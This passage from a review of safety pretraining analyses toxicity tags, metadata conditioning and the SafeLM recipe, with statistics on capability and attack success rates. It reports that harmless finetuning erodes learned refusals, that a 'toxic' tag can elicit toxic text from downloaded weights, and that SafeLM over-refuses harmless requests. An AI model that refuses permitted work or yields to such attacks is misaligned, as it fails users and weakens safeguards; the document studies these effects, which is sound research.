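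Their forum summary, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, contains both a broad and a narrow version of the claim. In the list of key findings, they state that conditional training "doesn't significantly hurt LMs' capabilities". Further down, they give what they call a simple and cautious takeaway, that the method can avoid a loss of capability for some preferences and some capabilities. The data support only the narrow version. For prose, they found no detectable loss with personal-data tags and probably a small one with toxicity tags. For code, they measured a loss of uncertain size. They set no margin in advance for any of these comparisons.

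These models were very small even for 2023. One of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs took about 3,500 times as much compute as one of these. The researchers chose LAMBADA and HumanEval because a 124-million-parameter model can achieve nontrivial scores on them. That was sensible, but it meant they could not examine multi-step reasoning or specialised knowledge. None of the models was post-trained as an assistant.

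Larger models could lose either more or less capability from tagging. They have more capacity to represent tagged and untagged text side by side, which might reduce the loss. But they also have more abilities to lose, including knowledge of subjects such as medicine or crime that a toxicity classifier rates badly. When a reader of the forum post asked whether the results would change with billions of parameters, the researchers replied that they were not sure. Their only evidence was that safety had kept improving as the models saw more data. They called this evidence weak, and it concerns the gain in safety rather than any lost capability.

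## 2023 to 2025: Tags and toxic data in larger models

In the same year as Korbak and colleagues, a group at NVIDIA tested toxicity tags in much larger models. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) trained models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters on text with toxicity tags, along with a matching model without tags at each size. The largest model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 1.5 × 10²² operations by the 6ND estimate, about 6,000 times as many as one of the 124-million-parameter runs.

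### Toxicity tags at up to 8.3 billion parameters

The NVIDIA researchers cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. In the more successful of their two methods, the tag was a short English instruction or label, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They put a "non-toxic" tag before 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1 and a "toxic" tag before 90% of those that scored 0.5 or more. About 65% of all samples had no tag, so these models trained mostly on ordinary text. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, only 1% of segments had no tag.

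The benchmark column averages LAMBADA, Winogrande, PIQA, HellaSwag and ANLI. The toxicity column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Parameters | Tokens | Benchmarks: twin → tag-trained, no tag in prompt | Toxicity: twin | Toxicity: tag-trained, no tag in prompt | Toxicity: tag-trained, "non-toxic" tag in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 192 billion | 47.5 → 47.9 | 36% | 33% | 15% |
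| 357 million | 300 billion | 48.2 → 48.7 | 35% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 192 billion | 52.6 → 53.3 | 37% | 34% | 15% |
| 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 54.4 → 53.7 | 37% | 34% | 14% |
| 8.3 billion | 300 billion | 64.9 → 65.3 | 35% | 30% | 11% |

The tag-trained models scored 0.26 points higher on average. If the effect is the same at every size and the five pairs count as independent repeats, the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to +0.9 points. Both assumptions are generous, and the researchers set no equivalence margin in advance. Still, this is reasonable evidence that a tag-trained model used without its tag scores within about one point of its counterpart.

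In their abstract, Prabhumoye and colleagues report a cut in toxicity of up to 61% with accuracy preserved on five benchmarks. They measured the 61% with the "non-toxic" tag in the prompt, but they left the tag out when measuring accuracy because the benchmarks only require the model to choose among answers, not to write freely. At 8.3 billion parameters, toxicity fell by about 70% with the tag but only 13% without it, so the benchmark scores come from the condition with the smaller reduction.

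The only capability test with the tag was E2E, a writing task scored by word overlap with a reference text. Across the four smaller configurations, scores with the tag ranged from 1.1 points below those of the matching untagged model to 2.2 points above. The paper gives no E2E score for the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

They also tested whether the models could recognise offensive text, where guessing scores 50. The untagged versions of the two smaller models scored between 50.0 and 53.8, too close to chance for comparisons to mean much. At 8.3 billion parameters, tagging raised the score from 54.7 to 61.7. Replacing the most toxic 4% of samples with harmless ones instead raised it to 61.0, so the gain does not depend on tags.

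A later test of the same two methods was less favourable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used them as comparisons for a 1-billion-parameter model and measured next-token losses of 2.71 and 2.73, against 2.60 for plain training. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, was therefore 12 to 14% higher, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues had reported an increase of under 1% for a 357-million-parameter model. The gap may arise because Li and colleagues describe the methods as annotating every sentence, which would disturb the text far more than a tag on a third of the long samples, but neither group tested this explanation.

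Google also used toxicity control tokens in its 2023 production model, PaLM 2. According to *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open pretraining corpus, Anil and colleagues wrote in PaLM 2's technical report that they identified toxic text with Perspective API. They did not state the threshold or the length of text they scored, and they described the control tokens too briefly for others to reproduce the method. Google's use of the tokens suggests that it found any loss of capability acceptable, but does not show how large the loss was.

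### Source tags and the final untagged phase

Tags can also serve capability directly. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled web documents with the address of the site they came from. Their method has two phases:

1. For the first 90% of training, the site's address precedes each document. The researchers calculate the loss only on the document, so the model does not learn to predict the address.
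2. For the last 10%, the model trains on ordinary documents without addresses, and the learning rate continues on the same schedule.

The scores below are averages over ten tests, with no address in the prompt.

| Parameters | Tokens | Standard training | Source tags, then untagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
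| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

At 1.6 billion parameters, a standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7. But Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once and sampled 1,000 questions per test, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±1.3 points on the average if the two models' answers are independent. They estimated run-to-run variation by repeating only the last 10% of a standard run, so their standard deviation of 0.1 points omits differences that arise earlier in training. The method also gained 1.1 and 0.8 points on two other web corpora, and its gains in all six comparisons are more convincing evidence.

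At 1.6 billion parameters, 85% of the total improvement came from two of the ten tests, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, while scores on PIQA and CommonsenseQA fell by about a point each. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.3 points at any model size.

Without the untagged phase, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained only on tagged documents averaged 50.3 when the prompt had no address, 5.4 points below standard training. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8% to 37.2%, and ARC-Challenge fell from 42.7% to 28.8%, which is close to guessing. PIQA lost only 1.4 points and Winogrande 1.5, so a study using only those two tests could have reported almost no damage. Mixing in 10% untagged documents throughout training also avoided the damage, with an average of 56.4.

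Random strings worked as well as the real addresses, as long as every document from one site had the same string. So the labels seem to help by marking which documents come from the same site, even when the labels are meaningless.

After the untagged phase, web addresses still affected the model's output. Invented addresses that suggested a quiz or study site raised its average on ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2, but barely changed the standard model's average. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples, the same model scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with a trivia site's address. Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic.

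A "safe" tag could therefore raise or lower benchmark scores, depending on how much knowledge the training text with that tag contained. The result without a tag cannot show which.

### When the prompt does not replace the tag

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied the missing-tag problem in an artificial language. They generated sequences from grammars with five levels of rules and two possible rule sets at each level, which gives 32 combinations. Depending on the run, tags revealed the rule sets at none, one, three or all five levels. In the runs with tags, only half the training sequences had one.

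The researchers then gave each model the start of a sequence, without a tag, and checked whether it completed the sequence grammatically.

| Levels revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Their explanation splits the model's prediction into two parts:

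p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) × p(j | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation and j is the tag. Tags in training make it easier for a model to learn p(y | x, j), how text continues once its type is known. But the model then has less need to learn p(j | x), how to recognise the type from the text. When the prompt is long, the type is easy to recognise and the model does as well as a model trained without tags, or better, but it fails when the prompt is only five tokens long.

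All four models had practically the same next-token loss on untagged text, so comparing their losses would not have revealed the failure. Benchmarks might not reveal it either, because their prompts can be much longer than the single short sentence that users often type. Gao and colleagues put five worked examples before each question in their main tests, and Prabhumoye and colleagues used 15 to 50 in their benchmarks.

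The risk for toxicity tags is probably smaller than the lower rows suggest. A two-valued tag carries about as much information as one level of Higuchi and colleagues' grammar, and the model trained with one level revealed did about as well as the untagged model on five-token prompts. Detailed harm categories or long annotations would be closer to the rows where performance collapsed. This is only an analogy, since real text gives many more clues to its type than an artificial grammar does.

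Users may get the model with or without the tag, depending on how the developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can insert the "non-toxic" tag before every conversation. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the tag out, or use the "toxic" one to get toxic text, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who relies on the tag for safety should therefore report capability with the tag in place and, if the weights are public, also report both safety and capability without it.

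### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that models pretrained on filtered data recognise toxic text less well. Li and colleagues followed up by asking whether more toxic text in pretraining would make a model easier to detoxify afterwards.

They trained 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan posts. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% of the corpus in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds at each step. The corpus therefore grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the model with the most 4chan data trained on 28% more tokens than the one with none. For MMLU, they also compared models after equal numbers of training tokens.

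| Share of 4chan text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests | 52% | 52% | 51% | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| MMLU, equal tokens | 31.2% | 31.5% | 32.1% | 32.4% | 32.8% | 31.4% |

The average across the eight tests is flat, but several of the tests had little room to fall. ARC-Challenge scores stayed at 25 or 26% and Winogrande scores at 51 to 53%, both about chance. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, dropped from 58% to 50% at the 10% share and recovered to 57% at 20%. The rise in MMLU scores up to a 20% share is slightly larger than the noise from the choice of questions alone. The tables give one figure per setting, so readers cannot see how much the two seeds differed.

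To detoxify the models, the researchers used inference-time intervention, which shifts activity in selected parts of the network away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts from two public datasets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

| Pretraining text | Intervention | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Next-token loss |
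|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without intervention, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but a weak intervention made it less toxic than the clean model at almost the same loss. The 4chan model was also less toxic after post-training on preference data, scoring 27.5 on Toxigen with a loss of 2.73, compared with 38.9 and 2.71 for the clean model.

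Li and colleagues list a new low in toxicity "without harming downstream performance" among their contributions. Their benchmark scores come from the base models before any detoxification, when the 4chan models were most toxic. After detoxification they measured only the loss, which rose from 2.60 to 3.23 (88% higher perplexity) in the setting with the lowest toxicity score. Their own figures therefore contradict the claim for the strong intervention, though it is plausible for the weak one.

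### Conditional pretraining in 2026

Two later experiments provide evidence on how tagging affects capability at larger scale, although neither used a harm label. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents on a five-step quality scale, then put each rating before the text. They trained 7.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 106 billion tokens and labelled only the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data.

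The average over eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7. GSM8K rose from 35.8% to 50.2%, far more than the margin of error of ±3.7 points for that number of questions, while ARC-Challenge fell by two points. The baseline, trained without labels, could also be given any of the quality labels in its prompt, so the prompt's wording alone does not explain the gain. In a related experiment, Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model on labelled data. That model did no better than the baseline when they left the label out of the prompt.

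These results make it unlikely that tags themselves worsen written answers, which was a concern after HumanEval scores dropped in the 124-million-parameter experiment. Cui and colleagues put one label before each document, whereas the earlier models saw a token before nearly every line of code. But a quality label steers the model towards text that helps on tests, which a harm label may not do.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed descriptions of the upcoming text into a 3-billion-parameter model through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. This made the controls harder to defeat with hostile prompts. Compared with a similarly finetuned Pythia-2.8B, the model scored lower on MMLU (35.0% against 38.6%) and ARC-Easy (55.0% against 59.6%), but slightly higher on ARC-Challenge (42.4% against 41.4%).

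Castillo and colleagues call this a minor drop and attribute it to repeated data, since their model trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. After correcting for guessing, the MMLU gap is about a quarter of Pythia's measured ability, which would not be minor. But every published score on these three tests is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests that Castillo and colleagues used 500 questions from each. The confidence interval on the MMLU difference would then be about ±6 points, which includes both no loss and a loss of nine points.

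The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the control channel, because the two models differ in architecture, corpus and amount of repetition. The researchers trained a closely matched pair at about 400 million parameters, but they report results for that pair only on steering and resistance to attack.

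## 2025: A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten and tagged text

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing about the corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made several changes at once to the corpus for SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text for harm, rewrote much of the harmful part, added refusals and moral lessons, and tagged unsafe passages. The abstract of the NeurIPS version reports that the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model complies with) fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with "no performance degradation on general tasks". But the capability scores in the paper's first version (April 2025) come from a model with an attack success rate of 20% or more.

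### Harm scores and rewritten text

The researchers used the corpus of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The corpus contains educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They rated documents for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. A text that scores 0 is suitable for everyone, including children. Mild profanity scores 1, mild medical advice without a disclaimer scores 2, and prejudiced remarks or non-graphic sexual content score 3. Slurs and extremist beliefs score 4, and hate speech, threats and instructions for crimes score 5.

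GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated a sample of web pages as a reference. Two classifiers then scored the training text: Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a much smaller model finetuned on the reference ratings. The researchers used the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. The score determined what they did with a document:

- Score 0: they kept the text as it was.
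- Scores 1 to 3: Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, rewrote the text for school students as a podcast script, a textbook chapter, a conversation between parent and child, or something similar. Its instructions were to keep the facts, explain why the topic is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own.
- Scores 4 and 5: a language model turned the text into a dialogue in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles of moral education, in the style of an educational website.

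The rewritten texts total over 100 billion tokens. In an example from the paper, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The excerpt printed in the paper omits the town, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The researchers had already rejected earlier instructions to the rewriting model because the rewrites lost too many details.

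A later audit suggests that false alarms were common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier released by Maini and colleagues to score a different web corpus. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then re-rated 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5. It confirmed the score for 2.7% of them and gave 61% a score of 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. The released classifier differs slightly from the combination that Maini and colleagues used for SafeLM, so the error rates may differ. If they were similar, many of SafeLM's refusal dialogues were based on harmless text.

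### The harm tag and SafeBeam

The researchers also marked unsafe text with a special token that means "potentially unsafe content". They inserted the token at random positions in each unsafe passage, with the number of insertions equal to 5% of the passage's length, and never put it in safe text. They tried rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

Korbak and colleagues started their models with a "good" token, but SafeLM users don't need to add any token to the prompt. The model learns to predict the tag wherever the text is harmful, and the probability it assigns to the tag serves as a warning during generation. Harmless training text never contains the tag, so an ordinary harmless prompt looks like the training data, which makes the missing-tag problem in Higuchi and colleagues' experiments less of a concern.

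The procedure that uses the warning signal is Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search writes several candidate texts in parallel and repeatedly keeps the most probable ones. SafeBeam adds a check at each step:

1. Extend each of the k current candidates with each of its N most probable next tokens, which gives k × N longer candidates.
2. For each of these, calculate the probability that the harm tag would come next.
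3. Discard the half with the highest probability of the tag.
4. Keep the k most probable texts among the rest, and repeat.

Step 3 has no threshold, so it discards half of the candidates even when the tag is very unlikely for all of them. In the solution to an arithmetic problem, for example, the probability of the tag might be one in a million for every candidate, and the correct next step could be among those discarded. Step 2 also slows generation, because the model has to process k × N candidates per token, while ordinary beam search processes k.

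### Training budget

Sources differ on how long SafeLM trained. The model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, gives a limit of 600 billion tokens (locuslab is the name under which the group publishes its models). The model names in locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining* also contain "600B". Minder and colleagues state that SafeLM used ten times the 100 billion tokens of their own small models, which would be one trillion. The developers' own configuration is the better source, and it gives

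C = 6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹¹) = 6.1 × 10²¹ operations.

With one trillion tokens, the compute C would be 1.0 × 10²². The lower figure is about 2,500 times the compute of one of Korbak and colleagues' runs and two fifths of what the NVIDIA group used for its 8.3-billion-parameter model.

Preparing the data may have taken more compute than the training. At two operations per parameter per token, one pass of the 7-billion-parameter classifier over all 600 billion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. Writing 100 billion tokens with Llama took at least another 1.6 × 10²¹. Other developers can skip part of this work by using the released rewritten text, and data preparation would take a smaller share of the total compute for a larger model. But at this size, two models with equal scores after equal training can still differ in total compute.

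The model card lists a single random seed, and the paper gives one score per recipe, without error bars. SafeLM's pretraining included safety data throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later varied the point at which safety data was introduced.

### Attack success rates

Maini and colleagues measured safety at three points. They first gave the base models harmful texts to complete. They tested the models again as assistants, after post-training that included refusals, and a third time after finetuning the assistants on math word problems from GSM8K. These problems are harmless, but finetuning on them tends to weaken refusals that a model learned only in post-training.

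| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training with refusals | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further finetuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After post-training, all three systems were almost perfectly safe, so the evidence for safety pretraining has to come from the other two rows. The researchers describe the increase in harmful compliance after finetuning on GSM8K as marginal for safety-pretrained models. That understates the increase for the model without SafeBeam, which went from complying with fewer than one in a hundred harmful requests to nearly one in four.

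They also added the changes to the data one at a time, and measured the attack success rate after the same finetuning on GSM8K.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% in the text, 23.0% in the charts |
| With the harm tag added | about 8% |

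Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe after finetuning. The researchers think this happened because a model that never sees harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion after they made a model easier to detoxify by adding 4chan posts to its training data.

Maini and colleagues call moral education the largest gain, but by their figures it lowered the rate by 2 to 5 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. The moral education result is a range because the paper gives two different rates for it. The 23.0% rate is more likely to be correct, since it appears in two charts.

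The 8% in the last row matches the result with SafeBeam, so it was probably measured with SafeBeam. There is no separate figure for a tagged model with ordinary generation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tag and how much from the search procedure. When the researchers added the tag only during post-training, the rate after finetuning was about 30%.

### The capability scores

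The table shows all nine tests. OpenBookQA has 500 elementary science questions with four options each. The last column compares the model trained with all the data changes to the raw-data model. Its 95% intervals assume the question counts given earlier for the other tests and treat the two models' answers as independent.

| Benchmark | Raw data | Score 0 only | With rewriting | With refusals and moral education | Last model minus raw |
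|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 45.1% | 46.4% | 46.9% | 45.8% | +0.7 ± 4.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.0% | 77.2% | 76.6% | 76.4% | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.8% | 20.2% | 20.9% | 20.0% | +1.2 ± 3.1 |
| GSM8K | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 4.7% | −2.3 ± 1.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.0% | 39.6% | 40.6% | 40.2% | −0.8 ± 6.1 |
| PIQA | 77.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% | −0.9 ± 2.7 |
| TriviaQA | 35.2% | 34.6% | 33.0% | 33.3% | −1.9 ± 1.2 |
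| Winogrande | 57.5% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 60.6% | +3.1 ± 3.8 |
| MMLU | 27.4% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 28.8% | +1.4 ± 1.1 |
| Average | 42.8% | 42.7% | 43.5% | 42.9% | +0.1 ± 1.1 |

The average supports a fairly strong claim of parity. Zhao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.21 points between runs on a similar average. If SafeLM's runs vary as much, the 90% interval for the difference is −0.9 to +1.1 points. Maini and colleagues did not set a margin for equivalence in advance, but few of the studies discussed so far come as close to demonstrating it.

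It is less clear what this average measures, because two of the nine tests suffer from floor effects. CommonsenseQA has five options, and all four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. They did only slightly better on MMLU, where the raw-data model scored 3.2% and the last model 5.1% after correction for guessing. The same models answered about three quarters of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, so the question format may explain the low scores, as with Madaan and colleagues' MMLU scores.

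Scores fell on GSM8K and TriviaQA, the only two tests in the table that require the model to write an answer. The average over the other seven rose from 49.0% to 49.7%, which cancelled out the drop.

For GSM8K, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.070 × 0.930 / 1,319 + 0.047 × 0.953 / 1,319) = 0.0091, or 0.91 points.

The 2.3-point drop is 2.5 times its standard error, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to −0.5. The model solved about 62 problems, a third fewer than the 92 the raw-data model solved.

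For TriviaQA, the standard error is

√(0.352 × 0.648 / 11,313 + 0.333 × 0.667 / 11,313) = 0.0063, or 0.63 points.

The drop here is 1.9 points, three times the standard error, with an interval from −3.1 to −0.7. This corresponds to about 215 fewer correct answers.

With nine tests, one or two differences can pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.56%. The TriviaQA drop is still significant after this correction, because a difference at least that large would occur only 0.26% of the time if there were no true difference. The corresponding probabilities for the GSM8K drop and the MMLU gain are 1.2% and 0.9%, so neither is significant after the correction. The Winogrande gain is not significant even without it.

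These intervals don't include variation between pretraining runs. In Madaan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation between runs on GSM8K was 0.52 points. Including it moves the upper end of the GSM8K interval to zero. A similar standard deviation on TriviaQA would move the upper end of that interval to zero too.

The intermediate models help separate the two cases. The GSM8K score fell, rose and fell again as the recipe changed, with no clear trend. The largest change was a drop from 7.7% to 4.7% when the researchers added refusals and moral education. These documents could have displaced useful text or changed how the model writes its solutions, but a 3-point drop at such low scores could also be partly luck.

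On TriviaQA, both models trained on rewritten text scored about 2 points below the raw-data model, most plausibly because of a small loss of factual recall. The two models came from separate pretraining runs, so the second result weakly replicates the first. A loss of recall also fits the Duluth example, in which names and dates disappeared from the printed rewrite.

Filtering did little measurable harm to capability in the tests by Maini and colleagues, as in the GLUE results of Korbak and colleagues. The model trained only on text with a score of 0 reached 34.6% on TriviaQA, 1.6 points above the model with rewritten text, and its overall average was practically the same as with raw data. These scores count against Maini and colleagues' argument that rewriting preserves facts, while training only on safe text "risks significant loss of factual coverage". The higher attack success rate is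 a stronger argument against filtering here.

### Two headline figures from different systems

The last model in the capability table is the one trained on refusals and moral education, whose attack success rate after finetuning was 20.0% or 23.0%. The table has no row for a model with the harm tag or for SafeBeam. The claim of unchanged capability therefore applies to a different system from the one that produced the 8.4% figure.

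| System | Attack success rate after finetuning | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Rewriting, refusals and moral education | 20.0% or 23.0% | 42.9% |
| The same with the harm tag and SafeBeam | 8.3% or 8.4% | Not reported |

The tag alone would probably reduce capability very little. In Minder and colleagues' corpus, the released classifier gave about 23% of documents a score above 0. If the share was similar in this model's training data and the researchers tagged all such text at 5% of positions, tags made up roughly 1% of the training tokens. NVIDIA's experiments with toxicity tags also suggest that the effect would be small.

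SafeBeam's effect on capability is a bigger unknown. SafeBeam changes only how the model generates text, so it doesn't affect the seven tests that researchers usually score from answer probabilities. It could affect GSM8K and TriviaQA, where scores had already fallen without it. The benchmark scores of Prabhumoye and colleagues have a similar gap.

Researchers could fill in the missing row without any new pretraining. The models locuslab has released include some with "metadata_5p" in their names, apparently those with tags at 5% of positions, and others trained on raw data. Researchers could run the two written tests on both kinds, with and without SafeBeam.

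The models that locuslab presents as SafeLM seem to be untagged. The checkpoint names in the base model's card and in locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* include terms for rewriting, refusals and moral education, but not for the tag. Someone who downloads these models probably gets the system with the known capability scores, not the one with the lowest attack success rate.

### A control with neutral rewriting

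Even for the untagged model, the comparison with raw data mixes the effect of the safety content with the effect of rewriting. Llama 3.1-8B, a larger model than SafeLM, turned web pages into clear, well-organised lessons. Such text can raise benchmark scores by itself and so hide a loss of capability caused by the safety content. *Rephrasing the Web*, a 2024 paper by Maini and other colleagues, had already presented rewriting as a way to make pretraining more efficient.

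The capability results are consistent with a hidden loss but are not enough to confirm one. The average score rose by 0.8 points when the researchers added rewritten text to the safest documents, and fell by 0.6 when they added refusals and moral education. Both changes are within the margin of error of about ±1.1 points. Adding the rewritten text also brought back subjects that the filter had removed, so the gain, if real, may not have come from the rewriting style.

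To separate the effects, researchers would need a model trained on neutral synthetic text:

- It would use the same score-0 documents as SafeLM.
- In place of the rewritten harmful pages, it would get an equal number of tokens that Llama had rewritten from harmless pages, in the same podcast, textbook and conversation formats.
- In place of the refusals and moral lessons, it would get equally long dialogues and articles in which someone asks a harmless question and receives a useful answer.

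The difference between this neutral model and SafeLM would estimate how much the safety content lowers performance. The difference between the neutral model and the one trained only on score-0 text would show the effect of synthetic text by itself. If the neutral model averaged 44.0%, SafeLM's 42.9% would mean that the safety content had lowered its average by 1.1 points, even though SafeLM matches the raw-data model. If the neutral model instead averaged about 43%, the parity claim would be much stronger.

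This control would take one more pretraining run, or 6.1 × 10²¹ operations, plus the compute for rewriting. Its absence matters less to a developer choosing between raw data and SafeLM's recipe, who also gets the benefit of the rewriting. A developer whose corpus already contains a lot of rewritten text gains less from the rewriting and might see only a loss in capability.

### Refusal of harmless requests

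A model can also become less useful by refusing too much, which none of the nine tests measures directly. Maini and colleagues checked this with 300 requests from PHTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful or controversial. GPT-4o-mini judged the safety-pretrained model's answers more helpful than the standard model's. They conclude that safety pretraining does not seem to increase over-refusal, but their introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" and refers to the same results.

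With 300 requests per model, the test would not detect a moderate increase. If each model refused one request in five, the 95% interval on the difference would be about ±6 points. The judge's instructions also include a category for answers in which the harm tag appears and cuts the text short. The published chart has no bar for this category, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

Minder and colleagues later compared SafeLM with their own method, which adds first-person reflections to pretraining documents. They measured over-refusal on two other sets of harmless requests, OR-Bench and XSTest. SafeLM refused 33.2% of these requests, while their own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. They then applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model. The resulting model refused 17.3% of the harmless requests but complied with more of the harmful ones.

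The base model was the same both times, so post-training must account for about half of the original refusals. The published assistant's low attack success rate also seems partly due to a general tendency to refuse.

The retest does not directly contradict the PHTest result, because Maini and colleagues compared two models with nearly identical post-training, and both may refuse a large share of harmless requests. To find out whether safety pretraining increases such refusals, Minder and colleagues would also have needed to test the raw-data model with SafeLM's post-training.

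## January 2026: Starting the safety data earlier or later

SafeLM's training mix contained safety data from the first step. In January 2026, Sam and colleagues, including two of SafeLM's developers, asked whether a later start would work better. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when they introduced the SafeLM project's rewritten text and refusals. Before that point, the models trained only on text rated safe.

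| Start of the safety data | Safe-only text | Mix with safety data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens |
| 100% | 600 billion tokens | None |

The model labelled 100% never received any safety data, so it shows the effect of filtering alone.

The best time to start the safety data depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, the base models whose safety data started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the safe-only model was the least safe. The model that started at 20% also remained the safest after finetuning on GSM8K. With SafeBeam, the search procedure that steers away from the harm tag, starting at 0% gave the safest models after the same finetuning.

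### The capability scores

The last column compares the model trained with safety data throughout with the safe-only model. Its 95% intervals use the same question counts as before and treat the two models' answers as independent.

| Benchmark | 0% | 20% | 60% | 100% (safe-only) | 0% minus 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 42.9% | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.9% | 0.0 ± 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.7% | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.6% | −1.9 ± 3.2 |
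| GSM8K | 7.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 4.9% | +2.5 ± 1.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.6% | 39.8% | 41.6% | 42.8% | −0.2 ± 6.1 |
| PIQA | 76.6% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 75.1% | +1.5 ± 2.8 |
| TriviaQA | 12.7% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% | +6.7 ± 0.8 |
| Winogrande | 58.8% | 58.7% | 58.0% | 59.4% | −0.6 ± 3.8 |
| Average | 37.2% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 36.1% | +1.1 ± 1.4 |

Sam and colleagues conclude that safety interventions "do not meaningfully degrade model capabilities" and that earlier ones appear to help slightly on average. They attribute this to the high quality of the synthetic text.

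The averages weakly support the second conclusion. The 0% model's 1.1-point advantage is within the margin of error, and TriviaQA accounts for 1.0 of those points. Without TriviaQA, the four averages are 41.3%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 41.1%. On the five multiple-choice tests, the safe-only model scores slightly higher than the 0% model (48.4% against 48.1%), so any benefit of an early start is confined to the two tests that require a written answer.

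The 0% model answered about 760 more TriviaQA questions correctly, a difference far too large to come from the choice of questions. The GSM8K difference is less certain. Its statistical significance is borderline after a correction for seven tests, and adding the variation between runs that Madaan and colleagues measured widens the interval to between +0.2 and +4.8 points.

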